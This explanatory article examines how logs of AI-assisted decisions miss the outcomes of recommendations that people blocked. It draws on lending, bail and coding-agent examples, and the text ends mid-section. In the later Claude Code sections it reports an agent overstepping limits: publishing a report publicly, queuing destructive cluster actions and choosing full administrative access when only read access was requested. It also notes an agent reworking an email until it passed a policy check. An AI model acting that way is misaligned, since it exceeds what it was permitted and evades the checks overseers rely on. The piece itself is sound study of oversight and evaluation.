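# Counterfactual blindness in AI-assisted decision logs: how to evaluate recommendations that people blocked

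## What does a decision log miss when a person blocks a recommendation?

"Counterfactual blindness" is a gap in the records of AI-assisted decisions. When a person blocks an action that an AI system proposed, nobody can observe how the action would have turned out. A log of completed actions therefore cannot show whether the person prevented harm or stopped something useful. The phrase is not an established technical term, and several fields study the same problem under other names.

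The problem arises wherever software advises and a person decides, as when a judge sees a risk score before setting bail or a programmer chooses whether to let an AI assistant run a command. A recommendation is an action that the system proposes or is about to take, and that nobody has yet allowed or blocked. The reviewer is whoever allows or blocks it, usually a person but sometimes an automated check that stands in for one. A blocked recommendation is one that the reviewer stops, and its counterfactual outcome is what would have happened if it had gone ahead.

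Judging a reviewer who blocked a recommendation requires knowing what would have happened if it had gone ahead. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce risk, and assesses its effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. Measuring that reduction means comparing the harm that occurred with the harm that would have occurred without the intervention. A log of completed deals doesn't allow this comparison, because it would look the same whether a clerk had stopped a hundred ruinous deals or a hundred excellent ones.

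### From proposal to payment

Suppose a wholesaler sells to shops on credit, with payment due within 30 days. An AI assistant reads each order, checks the customer's payment history and recommends shipping. A credit clerk then allows or blocks the shipment. If the clerk allows it, the warehouse sends the goods with an invoice, and a month later the accounts show either a payment or an unpaid debt.

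Many logs add an entry only when an action takes place. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026) gives this as the reason refusals are missing from audit logs. The document is one author's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. It draws on experience with running systems and includes no survey, so it explains the fault but gives little evidence of how common it is.

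For the wholesaler, the entries at each step would look like this:

| Step | Clerk ships; log of actions | Clerk blocks; log of actions | Clerk blocks; log of decisions as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Customer and amount, as part of the shipment entry | Nothing | Customer, amount, the assistant's recommendation |
| Review | Approval, implied by the shipment | Nothing | Who blocked the order, when and why |
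| Execution | Goods, date, invoice | Nothing | No shipment to record |
| Result | Paid or unpaid | Nothing | No result to record |

The table shows two different gaps. The record gap is information that once existed but was lost. The assistant recommended the order and a clerk blocked it, but nobody wrote this down, or nobody kept enough of it to examine. The outcome gap is information that never existed. The customer received no goods, and so had no invoice to pay or ignore. Better logging closes the record gap but cannot close the outcome gap, because there is no event to log.

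### The record gap

When a log omits a refusal, readers can misinterpret the entries around it. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) construct an example in which an AI agent queries customer records and then sends an email. The log records both actions but omits the agent's earlier attempt to send a different email, the policy check that blocked it, the rewriting that followed, and the human approval of the new version. An auditor reading the log cannot tell whether the email was routine or the agent reworked it until it got past the check.

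The same authors separate whether an entry exists from whether it is useful. A log may note that an agent called a database but omit the query and the data that came back. For the wholesaler, an entry reading "order blocked", with no amount, payment history or reason, would let a manager count the block but do little else with it. Nian and colleagues also acknowledge that a measure of how many steps a log covers does not by itself distinguish a step that never occurred from one that nobody recorded.

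Some products already record refusals. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a tool call is a request by the agent to use a tool, such as running a command. Elastic, which makes log-search software, lists one Claude Code event for the decision to permit or refuse a tool call and another for the outcome of running it. Anthropic's documentation describes a field for "accept" or "reject" and another for the source of the decision, such as a configuration rule or a user. An examiner can use such a log to count the refusals and see where they came from, but not to find out what a refused command would have done.

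When an AI system itself declines a request, there may be less of a record than when a person blocks a recommendation. According to an individual draft submitted to the IETF in January 2026, such refusals typically leave no record that an outsider could verify. The draft proposes a standard set of claims for recording each refusal, which addresses only the missing records.

### The outcome gap

*Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (Kamat, 2026) describes an automated trading system that screens digital tokens and buys those that pass its filters. When the system accepts a token, the operator has the purchase price, later price movements, the sale price and the profit or loss, but when it rejects one, the operating record typically contains only a code for the filter that the token failed. The code gives the reason for the rejection but doesn't show whether that reason was a good one.

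Kamat compares this with older examples. A detained defendant has no record of conduct on release, and an applicant who was denied a loan has no repayment record. Trading differs because a rejected token still has a market price, which the operator can look up later. That price doesn't fully show what would have happened, since the purchase itself might have moved the market or gone through on worse terms.

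So the size of the outcome gap depends on whether the relevant result occurs without the action. Prices mostly continue either way, but a shop can't pay an invoice it never received, and the wholesaler has nowhere to look up whether it would have.

### A thousand orders and four cases

Suppose the assistant recommends shipping 1,000 orders on credit. Staff ship 900 and block 100. Of the 900 customers who receive goods, 855 pay and 45 do not. The 100 blocked customers neither pay nor default.

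Entering those 100 in a spreadsheet as either "no default" or "losses prevented" would record a guess as data. The first would mean assuming that every customer would have paid, and the second that every customer would have defaulted.

A recommendation was good if the customer would have paid and bad if the customer would not. Staff either allowed it or blocked it. That gives four cases:

| | Staff shipped | Staff blocked |
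|---|---|---|
| Good recommendation: customer would pay | Rightly allowed: 855 | False block: unknown |
| Bad recommendation: customer would not pay | Missed: 45 | Caught: unknown |
| Total | 900 | 100 |

The log records how the 900 shipped orders turned out. For blocked orders, it gives only the total, and only if someone recorded the blocks. It doesn't show how many of the blocked orders would have turned out well or badly, and the results of the shipped orders don't show this either.

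Two measures of the staff's work depend on it. The catch rate is the share of all bad recommendations that the reviewer blocked. A false block is a block on a recommendation that would have turned out well. Write *x* for the number of blocked customers who would have defaulted. Then:

- catch rate = *x* / (*x* + 45)
- number of false blocks = 100 − *x*

If *x* were 20, staff would have caught 20 of 65 bad orders, a catch rate of about 31 per cent, and made 80 false blocks. Those 80 would be 80 per cent of all blocks but only 8.6 per cent of the 935 good orders that the assistant recommended, so anyone who quotes a "false-block rate" has to name the denominator. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard statistical terms, "false discovery rate" for the share of blocks that were mistaken and "false positive rate" for the share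 of good cases that were blocked. Calculating either rate requires *x*, which the log does not record.

The 45 unpaid invoices are therefore the only visible errors. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) points out that in lending, the visible error of lending to someone who defaults most directly harms the lender, while the invisible error of refusing someone who would have repaid most directly harms the applicant. A clerk whose manager looks only at unpaid invoices can improve the figures by blocking more orders, and the figures will not show any lost sales to customers who would have paid.

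In lending data, cases with no recorded outcome can outnumber those with one. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) re-examines the records of a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. Repayment is unobserved for the other 5,780 applicants, 59 per cent of the total. They are not a random sample, because the bank declined the people it judged most likely to default. A scorecard guided the bank's decisions, so this was not a case of staff overruling an AI assistant, but the same kind of outcome is missing when a person blocks a recommendation.

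### When a person overrides a warning

When the AI system advises against an action and the person goes ahead anyway, the missing outcome is that of not acting. If the assistant recommends refusing an order and the clerk ships it, the log will show whether the customer paid, but not what would have happened if the clerk had refused the order.

D'Amour encountered both situations as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning in microlending. Human loan officers had already decided on the applications, and the AI system evaluated them afterwards. When the system predicted default on a loan that an officer had made, the prediction could be checked against repayment data. But when the system would have approved an application that an officer had refused, there was no repayment data because no loan had been made.

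When a lender overrides a warning and makes a loan, the log doesn't show what would have happened if the lender had refused. This gap matters little because a refused loan cannot default, a result D'Amour treats as fixed by definition. One observed repayment or default is therefore enough to check the warning. The wholesaler is in nearly the same position, except that a shop refused credit might have paid in advance, and the log cannot show whether it would have.

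Bail decisions are harder because holding back does not have a fixed result. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe a classification from earlier work that sorts defendants by what they would do under each decision. A preventable case is a person who would engage in misconduct only if released, a risky case is one who would do so whatever the judge decided, and a safe case is one who would not do so either way. When a judge releases someone against an algorithm's advice and the person stays out of trouble, the case was safe and the warning was unnecessary. If the person commits an offence, the log shows the offence but not whether the case was preventable or risky, and so not whether following the warning would have helped.

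Their own data come from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the arrested person go without depositing money. A risk assessment tool recommended one or the other. In the 948 cases where judges saw the recommendation, they departed from it in both directions:

| | Tool recommended signature bond | Tool recommended cash bail |
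|---|---|---|
| Judge set signature bond | 543 | 162 |
| Judge set cash bail | 70 | 173 |

In the 162 overridden warnings, the court could observe whether people returned for their hearings or committed new offences. Nobody can observe how the people in the 70 blocked recommendations would have behaved on a signature bond. Some of them may have paid the bail and gone free, but any record of their conduct would show how they behaved with money at stake, not how they would have behaved on the bond the tool recommended.

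### The same problem in other fields

The closest published wording to "counterfactual blindness" is in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), which speaks of being "blind to the true label" for part of a population because of what people decided. Three established terms cover the same ground:

- Selective labels is the term in machine learning, from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, *The Selective Labels Problem*: whether a defendant fails to return to court is observable only if the judge releases the defendant.
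- Reject inference is the term in lending, and strictly it names the attempted cure, which is to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid when, as *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) sets out, repayment is observable only for accepted ones.
- Verification bias is the term in diagnostic testing: *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate screening, where doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood test exceeds a threshold, and so learn little about cancer in the rest.

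Doctors verify the people whom a medical test flags, whereas the wholesaler learns results only for orders that its staff did not flag, so leaving out the missing results causes opposite errors. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, leaving out unverified patients makes a test's sensitivity, the medical counterpart of the catch rate, look better than it is. Leaving out the wholesaler's 100 blocked orders would make the staff's catch rate look worse than it is. Only the 45 bad orders that the staff missed would remain, so the catch rate would be zero.

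## Why can't the results of executed actions fill the gap?

The wholesaler knows how 900 of its 1,000 orders turned out, but those results aren't enough to estimate how the other 100 would have turned out. Staff decided which orders to ship, and they blocked the ones they expected to go unpaid. If they had any skill at this, the blocked orders would have gone unpaid more often than the shipped ones, and the wholesaler can't tell from the shipped orders how much more often.

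The figure to estimate is the unassisted failure rate, meaning the share of recommended orders that would have gone unpaid if the wholesaler had shipped all of them. It is a weighted sum:

- unassisted failure rate = (share shipped × failure rate of shipped orders) + (share blocked × failure rate of blocked orders)

Write *b* for the failure rate that the blocked orders would have had. With the wholesaler's figures:

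- unassisted failure rate = 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × *b* = 4.5% + 0.1 × *b*

The log supplies both shares and the 5 per cent. It cannot supply *b*, because the warehouse never shipped a blocked order.

### The range that the log allows

Without further assumptions, *b* could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The unassisted failure rate is 4.5 per cent if all 100 blocked customers would have paid, and 14.5 per cent if none would have.

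The range for the catch rate, the share of bad orders that staff stopped, is much wider. It is *x* / (*x* + 45), where *x* is the number of blocked customers who would have defaulted. Since *x* can be anywhere from 0 to 100, the catch rate can be anywhere from 0 to 69 per cent (100/145).

These limits are called worst-case bounds. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) traces the approach to work that the economist Charles Manski began publishing in 1989.

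More orders would not narrow the range. If the wholesaler handled 100,000 orders in the same proportions, it would know the failure rate of shipped orders very precisely, but *b* could still be anything. Recording more about each order would not help by itself either. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) considers an analyst who assumes nothing about how people selected the cases. Among unobserved cases with the same recorded details, any failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent then fits the data.

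The width of the range depends on the share of cases that people blocked. At the wholesaler, people blocked 10 per cent, so the range for the unassisted failure rate is 10 percentage points wide. The German bank in Bücker's study accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, and 169 of them defaulted, so the default rate across all its applicants could lie anywhere between 1.7 and 60.8 per cent.

The range has an upper end only because the worst an order can do is fail. If the wholesaler measured losses in money, the upper end would depend on the largest loss that a blocked order could have caused. If an AI agent's blocked command might have deleted a company's database, the worst case includes the cost of losing it, which could exceed all the losses in the log combined.

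Some comparisons are possible despite the missing results. Suppose 60 of the shipped orders went to shops with two late payments on file, and 40 of those shops defaulted. A rule that blocked these 60 orders as well as the original 100 would have prevented 40 defaults and wrongly blocked 20 orders, so it would have made 20 fewer errors than the staff did. This holds whatever the original 100 customers would have done, because the staff and the rule both block those orders and so make the same number of errors on them.

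Liu and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind. They study algorithms judged on their accuracy for each of two groups and on whether both groups receive a given decision equally often. To test whether an existing algorithm could be improved, they fill in every missing result as if that algorithm had been right. If an alternative still makes fewer errors for both groups without being less fair, they can construct a single algorithm that does so whatever the missing results were.

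The proof requires that each result be either good or bad, and that both sorts have been observed for every kind of case. The October 2026 draft contains no application to real data, which it describes as still under way.

### Two assumptions that would allow an estimate

An analyst who wants one figure rather than a range has to assume something about the blocked orders. The usual approach needs two assumptions:

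- Complete record: the log holds everything the reviewer used that bears on the result. Among cases with the same recorded details, the choice to allow or block then says nothing further about how the case would have turned out. Statisticians call this "missing at random".
- Overlap: for every kind of case in the log, the reviewer sometimes allowed it, so there is at least some chance of seeing a result.

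Liu and colleagues show that, given enough data, these assumptions together determine an algorithm's error rates exactly. The calculation is simple when the log records only one detail. Suppose it separates established customers from new ones:

| | Shipped | Unpaid | Failure rate | Blocked | Estimated failures among blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established customers | 750 | 15 | 2% | 50 | 1 |
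| New customers | 150 | 30 | 20% | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 900 | 45 | 5% | 100 | 11 |

The last column applies each group's observed failure rate to its blocked orders. By this estimate, 11 of the 100 blocked orders would have failed, so the unassisted failure rate is 5.6 per cent and the catch rate is 11/56, or about 20 per cent.

An equivalent method weights the shipped orders. Staff shipped 150 of the 200 orders from new customers, so each shipped order stands for 1.33 orders, and the 30 failures count as 40. In the same way, the 15 failures among established customers count as 16, and the total is again 56. Liu and colleagues use this kind of weighting. When the log holds many details instead of one, they use machine learning to estimate the chance that a result is observed.

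The weighting doesn't work without overlap between blocked and executed actions. If staff block every order above £50,000, no shipped order of that size can represent the blocked ones, and calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. An analyst could extrapolate the pattern from smaller orders, but couldn't use the log to check whether it holds above £50,000.

### When the reviewer knows something that the log omits

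The complete-record assumption is the harder one to defend when the reviewer is a person. Suppose the clerk phones new customers before deciding, and nobody records the calls. Some customers sound well organised, but others turn out to be closing down, and the clerk blocks their orders.

Suppose 40 of the 50 new customers whose orders the clerk blocked would have defaulted. Adding the one expected default among established customers gives 41 bad orders caught, so the true catch rate is 41/86, or about 48 per cent. The log contains the same rows as before, so the estimate from it is still 20 per cent.

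The estimate goes wrong because it treats new customers the clerk blocked as no different from those the clerk approved. It gives the clerk credit only for what a rule based on the recorded details could have achieved. The complete-record assumption therefore rules out in advance that a person adds anything to the AI system, even when that is the question under study.

The estimate will instead be too generous if the clerk blocks shops because of a prejudice unrelated to payment and happens to turn away better customers than the record suggests.

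Several sources identify unrecorded knowledge as the main obstacle. Liu and colleagues call it "soft information" and give interviews, documents and unlogged history as examples. D'Amour refers to a human decision-maker's "intangibles", which prevent analysts from filling in the missing results without bias. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), the problem is more serious when past decisions relied on factors absent from the data, as human decisions commonly do. Rambachan and colleagues add that loan applicants also affect which results can be observed, because a bank sees repayment only if the applicant accepts its terms, and applicants too have private information.

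*The Selective Labels Problem*, the 2017 paper that gave the problem its name in machine learning, already allowed for such factors, which it calls "unobservables". Economists had studied selectively observed data for decades, but this paper set out the problem for people who evaluate predictive models against human decisions. It uses differences in leniency between decision-makers to avoid estimating the missing results.

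D'Amour describes a way to compare decision-makers using two figures that are always observable: the acceptance rate, which is 90 per cent for the wholesaler, and bad results as a share of all cases, including blocked ones, which is 4.5 per cent. A manager can report both without assuming anything about the blocked orders, although neither figure is a catch rate.

Automated review has the opposite problem. If a program blocks every order with a risk score above a fixed limit, and the log includes the score, then the log records everything that determined the decision. But the program never allows an order above the limit, so the scores of blocked and executed orders don't overlap.

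Human reviewers usually produce some overlap, since they treat cases with the same recorded details differently. They often do so because they know something the log omits, but an estimate needs variation that is unrelated to the likely result. Liu and colleagues describe one process that would produce such variation, in which chance decides each case with odds that depend only on recorded details. Few reviewers decide this way unless someone designs the process to make them.

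### Trying out different failure rates

Between assuming nothing and assuming a complete record, an analyst can ask how the answer changes as the blocked orders get worse. This is a sensitivity analysis. For the wholesaler, it starts from the 5 per cent failure rate of shipped orders and supposes that blocked orders would have failed at some multiple of it:

| Failure rate of blocked orders, relative to shipped | Bad orders among the 100 blocked | Catch rate | False blocks | Unassisted failure rate |
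|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same (5%) | 5 | 10% | 95 | 5.0% |
| 2 times (10%) | 10 | 18% | 90 | 5.5% |
| 4 times (20%) | 20 | 31% | 80 | 6.5% |
| 10 times (50%) | 50 | 53% | 50 | 9.5% |

The top row describes staff who choose which orders to block no better than chance. They block 10 per cent of all orders, so they stop 10 per cent of the bad ones. A catch rate of 10 per cent is therefore no evidence of skill here, and with any skill the true rate would be higher.

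Even if blocked orders would have failed at ten times the rate of shipped orders, half of the blocks are mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose an unpaid order loses the wholesaler £1,000 and a paid one earns £200. Leaving aside the clerks' wages, blocking the 100 orders saved money if at least 17 of the customers would have defaulted, about 3.3 times the failure rate of shipped orders. The manager therefore only needs to know whether *b* is likely to be above or below 17 per cent.

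Rambachan and colleagues use a more elaborate version of the same reasoning. They limit how far the failure rate of unselected cases may differ from that of selected cases with the same recorded details, then calculate the range of conclusions consistent with those limits. An analyst can set the limits separately for each kind of case, allowing a large difference for new customers, where a phone call might matter a lot, and a small one for customers with ten years of payments on file.

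Other methods of sensitivity analysis require analysts to judge how strongly hidden factors influenced the original decision. Rambachan and colleagues argue that this may be hard because other people made the decision, often several of them in sequence. They think a limit on the difference in results is easier to reason about.

They applied their method to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. An analysis that ignored hidden factors suggested that a credit score was more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. They then calculated a "breakdown" level, the difference between funded and unfunded applications at which the gap between income groups would disappear. Changing the assumption also considerably changed which applicants their own models rated as high or low risk, and so who might receive credit.

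Neither a sensitivity analysis nor the log can show which row of the table is true, so evidence has to come from elsewhere. Rambachan and colleagues discuss one possible source, a proxy outcome, which is a related result available for everyone, such as default on other credit products. The wholesaler could ask a credit agency how many of the 100 blocked shops failed to pay other suppliers in the following months. A shop might pay one supplier and not another, so the answer would not give *b* directly. But if 40 of the blocked shops had defaulted elsewhere, compared with 5 per cent of the shops that received goods, a manager would have good reason to discount the top rows.

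### Removing the reviewer

The 5 per cent of shipped orders that go unpaid reflects the decisions of both the assistant and the clerk, so it doesn't show that the assistant is reliable enough to work without the clerk. Without the clerk, the wholesaler would also ship the orders that the clerk now blocks. If those orders went unpaid at ten times the rate of the others, the overall rate would rise to 9.5 per cent, and unpaid orders would rise from 45 to 95 in every thousand orders, including those now blocked.

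The results of executed actions make the system look better than it is whenever blocked actions are worse than executed ones, and this bias grows as the reviewer gets better. Suppose an assistant recommends 1,000 orders and the clerk reviewing them blocks only the 100 bad ones. Every shipped order gets paid for, so the log shows no mistakes even though one in ten recommendations was bad, and the evidence for removing the clerk looks strongest when removal would do the most damage.

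If every blocked customer would instead have paid, the failure rate without the clerk would be 4.5 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in the log, and the wholesaler would gain 100 sales. The log doesn't show which of these situations the manager is in.

Ben-Michael and colleagues asked how the risk assessment tool used in Dane County's bail decisions would have performed if its recommendations had been final. The results of following the tool are unknown in 70 cases, where it recommended a signature bond but the judge set cash bail. These blocked recommendations make up 7.4 per cent of the 948 cases where judges saw the tool's advice.

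Suppose unnecessary bail and unwise release count as equally bad errors. In each of the 70 cases, either the tool or the judge was wrong, but not both. Under D'Amour's formula for a comparison with a single group of human decisions, the difference in error rates then has a possible range of twice 7.4 per cent, or 14.8 percentage points. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow this range by also using the cases in which judges did not see the tool's advice.

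Even so, the researchers could reach a conclusion, because in most of the disagreements the judge was more lenient than the tool. In 162 cases, judges set a signature bond against the tool's advice, and the researchers could observe how people behaved on that bond. If more than 70 of those people behaved well, following the tool's advice would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judges imposed, even if the judges were wrong to impose bail in all 70 of the other disagreements.

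Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool alone would have set bail unnecessarily much more often than judges did. When the outcome was new violent crime, it would also have made more errors overall than a judge working without it. A large language model available in 2024 also did worse than the judge. They present these results, which are based on interim data from the trial, as an illustration of their method.

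The wholesaler could not do the same with its log. The assistant recommended all 1,000 orders, so every disagreement between it and the staff is a block, and no blocked order has a result. Logs of an AI agent's proposed actions are usually like this, because a reviewer can disagree only by blocking an action.

All of these calculations also assume that people would behave the same way once the reviewer was gone. D'Amour notes that the framework of Ben-Michael and colleagues requires each result to depend only on the decision in that case, not on who or what made it or on the decisions in other cases. That may hold for past orders, but shops that learn nobody checks their orders any more might place larger ones, and the failure rate could then exceed even 14.5 per cent.

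### Retraining on executed actions

If the wholesaler retrains its assistant on orders with a known result, the blocked orders drop out of the training data. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* describes how this changes what the model learns. The wholesaler wants to know how likely a customer is to pay, but the model learns this only for orders that a person has already judged worth shipping.

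In the example with the telephone calls, 30 of the 150 new customers who received goods failed to pay, and 40 of the 50 whom the clerk blocked would also have failed to pay. The true failure rate for new customers is therefore 70 in 200, or 35 per cent, but a model trained on shipped orders will estimate it at 20 per cent and keep understating the risk in its recommendations. Because the clerk will keep blocking the worst of these customers, next month's data will again show 20 per cent. Retraining won't correct the error as long as the clerk keeps preventing these failures, because they never enter the training data.

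As a partial remedy, the same paper proposes learning from the reviewers' decisions where they consistently agree and from observed results elsewhere. The wholesaler could treat an order as bad if every clerk always blocks orders of that kind. This helps if the clerks are right when they agree, but the model will also copy any mistake they all share.

Evidence from bail decisions suggests that this problem occurs in practice. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* notes that conventional predictions for these decisions use only the conduct of defendants whom judges released. The paper uses the nearly random assignment of judges to cases in New York City to correct for this, and the corrected algorithms predicted misconduct more accurately.

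A model that does the blocking itself can also preserve errors of excessive caution. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small example constructed to show how bad this can get. Nine in ten loan applicants are of type A and one in ten is of type B, and all of them would repay. The model has a single adjustable number, between zero and a fixed maximum. Raising it makes type B look safer and type A look riskier. The lender accepts anyone whose chance of repaying is at least 50 per cent according to the model.

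If the lender had results for every applicant, the best available setting would be zero, which gives each applicant a 50 per cent chance of repaying, so the lender would accept them all. At any setting above zero, the lender accepts only type B. Those applicants all repay, and retraining on their results pushes the setting up to its maximum. If the maximum is 3, the model gives type A applicants a 5 per cent chance of repaying, although all of them would repay. Each round of retraining reinforces the mistake because the lender never makes the loans to type A that would disprove it.

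The example matters for performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the behaviour they predict. For instance, a lender's model might lead applicants to present their finances differently, so that later applicants differ from those in the model's training data.

Earlier work showed that repeated retraining can settle on a stable model, one that is the best choice for the population that results from using it. This requires the population to react mildly enough to each new model, and it assumes that the lender sees everyone's results. Valdrighi and colleagues show that when the lender doesn't see everyone's results, retraining can end as far from the stable model as the settings allow, even if nobody changes their behaviour.

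Some recently proposed designs for AI agents make this possible. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) suggests placing a lightweight predictor in front of a resource-intensive AI system. The predictor scores each possible action, the system carries out those that score above a threshold, and the results update the predictor. If the predictor wrongly scores a useful kind of action below the threshold, the system will not carry it out, so no result will correct the score. The paper accepts that its method does not replace exploration, meaning trying actions of uncertain value to learn from them, and that exploration reduces the hoped-for savings.

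Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping the rejected applicants in the training data. For each one, the lender sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability of repayment, and trains the model against the less favourable limit. Limits of 0 and 100 per cent make this approach very cautious.

To narrow the limits, the authors assume that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. Suppose the chance of repaying can change by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of difference between two applicants, and one kind of accepted applicant repays 60 per cent of the time. A rejected applicant two units away must then have a chance between 30 and 90 per cent. Under this assumption, the retrained model stays within a fixed distance of the stable one, although the authors do not prove that it converges.

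They tested the method in a lending simulation based on credit score data, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The average gap between the limits for rejected applicants shrank to about 8 percentage points, and the model came closer than the other methods to one trained on every applicant's results. A method that reused data from earlier rounds did almost exactly as badly as training on the latest accepted applicants alone, so a longer history of accepted cases didn't help. Another standard correction gave very inaccurate answers, possibly because it depends on overlap, which a fixed threshold rules out.

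In the main experiments, the model was given the correct value for how quickly the chance of repaying can change. A real lender with a fixed threshold cannot work that value out from accepted applicants alone. A further experiment estimated it using a small group of applicants whom the simulated lender accepted at random.

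## What do override rates and counts of blocked actions show?

Organisations can count blocked actions even though they cannot see how those actions would have turned out. The usual figures are the override rate, which is the share of recommendations that reviewers block, and the approval rate, which is the share they approve. The wholesaler's override rate is 10 per cent.

An override rate depends on the recommendations as well as on the reviewer. Write *p* for the share of recommendations that are bad, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the share of good recommendations that the reviewer blocks. Then:

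- override rate = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

The log supplies only the total on the left. Very different values of *p*, *c* and *f* can produce it.

### Two clerks with the same override rate

Suppose two clerks each review 100 orders and block 10 of them:

| | Clerk A | Clerk B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Unpaid orders among the 90 shipped | 0 | 0 |
| Bad orders among the 10 blocked (not in the log) | 10 | 0 |
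| False blocks (not in the log) | 0 | 10 |

Clerk A received ten bad orders and stopped them all, while Clerk B received none and turned away ten customers who would have paid. Payment results don't distinguish the two clerks either, because every order they shipped was paid for.

The override rate limits how many good actions a reviewer can have blocked and how many bad ones they can have caught. A clerk who blocks 10 of 100 orders cannot have made more than 10 false blocks. If a manager knows from another source that about 20 of the orders were bad, the clerk cannot have caught more than about half of them. Without an estimate of how many actions were bad, a low override rate is not evidence of poor protection.

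### Why users approve 97 per cent of prompts

Claude Code asks users for permission before certain actions, such as running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. The article argues for replacing most prompts with "auto mode", in which an automated classifier reviews each action.

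Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high approval rate is a sign that many users approve by reflex. Both explanations fit the number. If 3 in every 100 prompts are dangerous, a careful user who rejects only those will approve 97 per cent. A user who rejects 3 in 100 at random will also approve 97 per cent, but will catch only 3 per cent of the dangerous ones on average.

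The figure for plans shows that users don't approve everything Claude proposes. It is weaker evidence that they read commands carelessly. A plan covers a whole piece of work, and a user may reject it because it leaves something out or takes an approach they dislike. There are fewer reasons to reject a single command, so users could read both with equal care and still reject far more plans.

A user may also read a prompt carefully and misjudge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had allowed actions to run without prompts. In 31, the prompt gave them too little information, since prompts show commands but not their effects on the user's files. A request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. These reports show ways that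 approval can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent.

The 97 per cent also covers only the prompts that users still see. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. If the rules mostly remove safe commands, the remaining prompts are riskier than average, and approving 97 per cent of them is more worrying. But if the least careful users have switched the prompts off, the people still answering them are more careful than average.

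People who switch off approval prompts don't always pay less attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These interruptions are a form of oversight, but an approval rate doesn't count them.

Better evidence of mistaken approval comes from experiments in which researchers know which actions a user should refuse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested people on actions that went beyond what their task required. Some participants wrote rules in advance for what an agent could do freely, had to ask about or could never do. These participants saw fewer prompts for overreaching actions than people using the other designs, but approved a larger share of those prompts. The agents carried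 out 148 overreaching actions under these rules, and users personally approved 133 of them.

People do approve actions they should refuse, and giving them fewer prompts doesn't necessarily help. But this doesn't show how many of the approvals in Claude Code's 97 per cent approval rate were mistakes. Measuring that requires prompts with a known right answer in Claude Code itself, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

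### Denials in one session in ten

Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because frequent prompts were leading its engineers to bypass permission checks. Anthropic reports that the classifier denied at least one action in about 10 per cent of Gusto's sessions since mid-May, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks".

The figure shows that the classifier sometimes blocks actions. Engineers who had been bypassing all checks would have had no denials, so this is a real change. But "real work" presumably means stopping harmful actions, and the 10 per cent could consist entirely of harmless ones. The figure is even weaker support for the claim about legitimate tasks, because every mistaken denial adds to the count that Anthropic offers as evidence of success.

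Counting by session also hides how often the classifier intervenes. Suppose two companies each log 100 sessions of 100 actions. At the first, the classifier denies one action in each of ten sessions, or 0.1 per cent of all actions. At the second, it denies 50 actions in each of ten sessions, or 5 per cent of all actions. Both companies would report denials in 10 per cent of sessions.

Anthropic also describes three actions that the classifier stopped inside the company. In one, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In another, it tried to kill processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. These are persuasive examples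 of useful blocks, but Anthropic selected them, so they don't show what share of all denials, at Anthropic or at Gusto, were useful.

### Comparing harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm that occurred under manual approval and under auto mode, which is more informative than counting denials. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, and only from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on both how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

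Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

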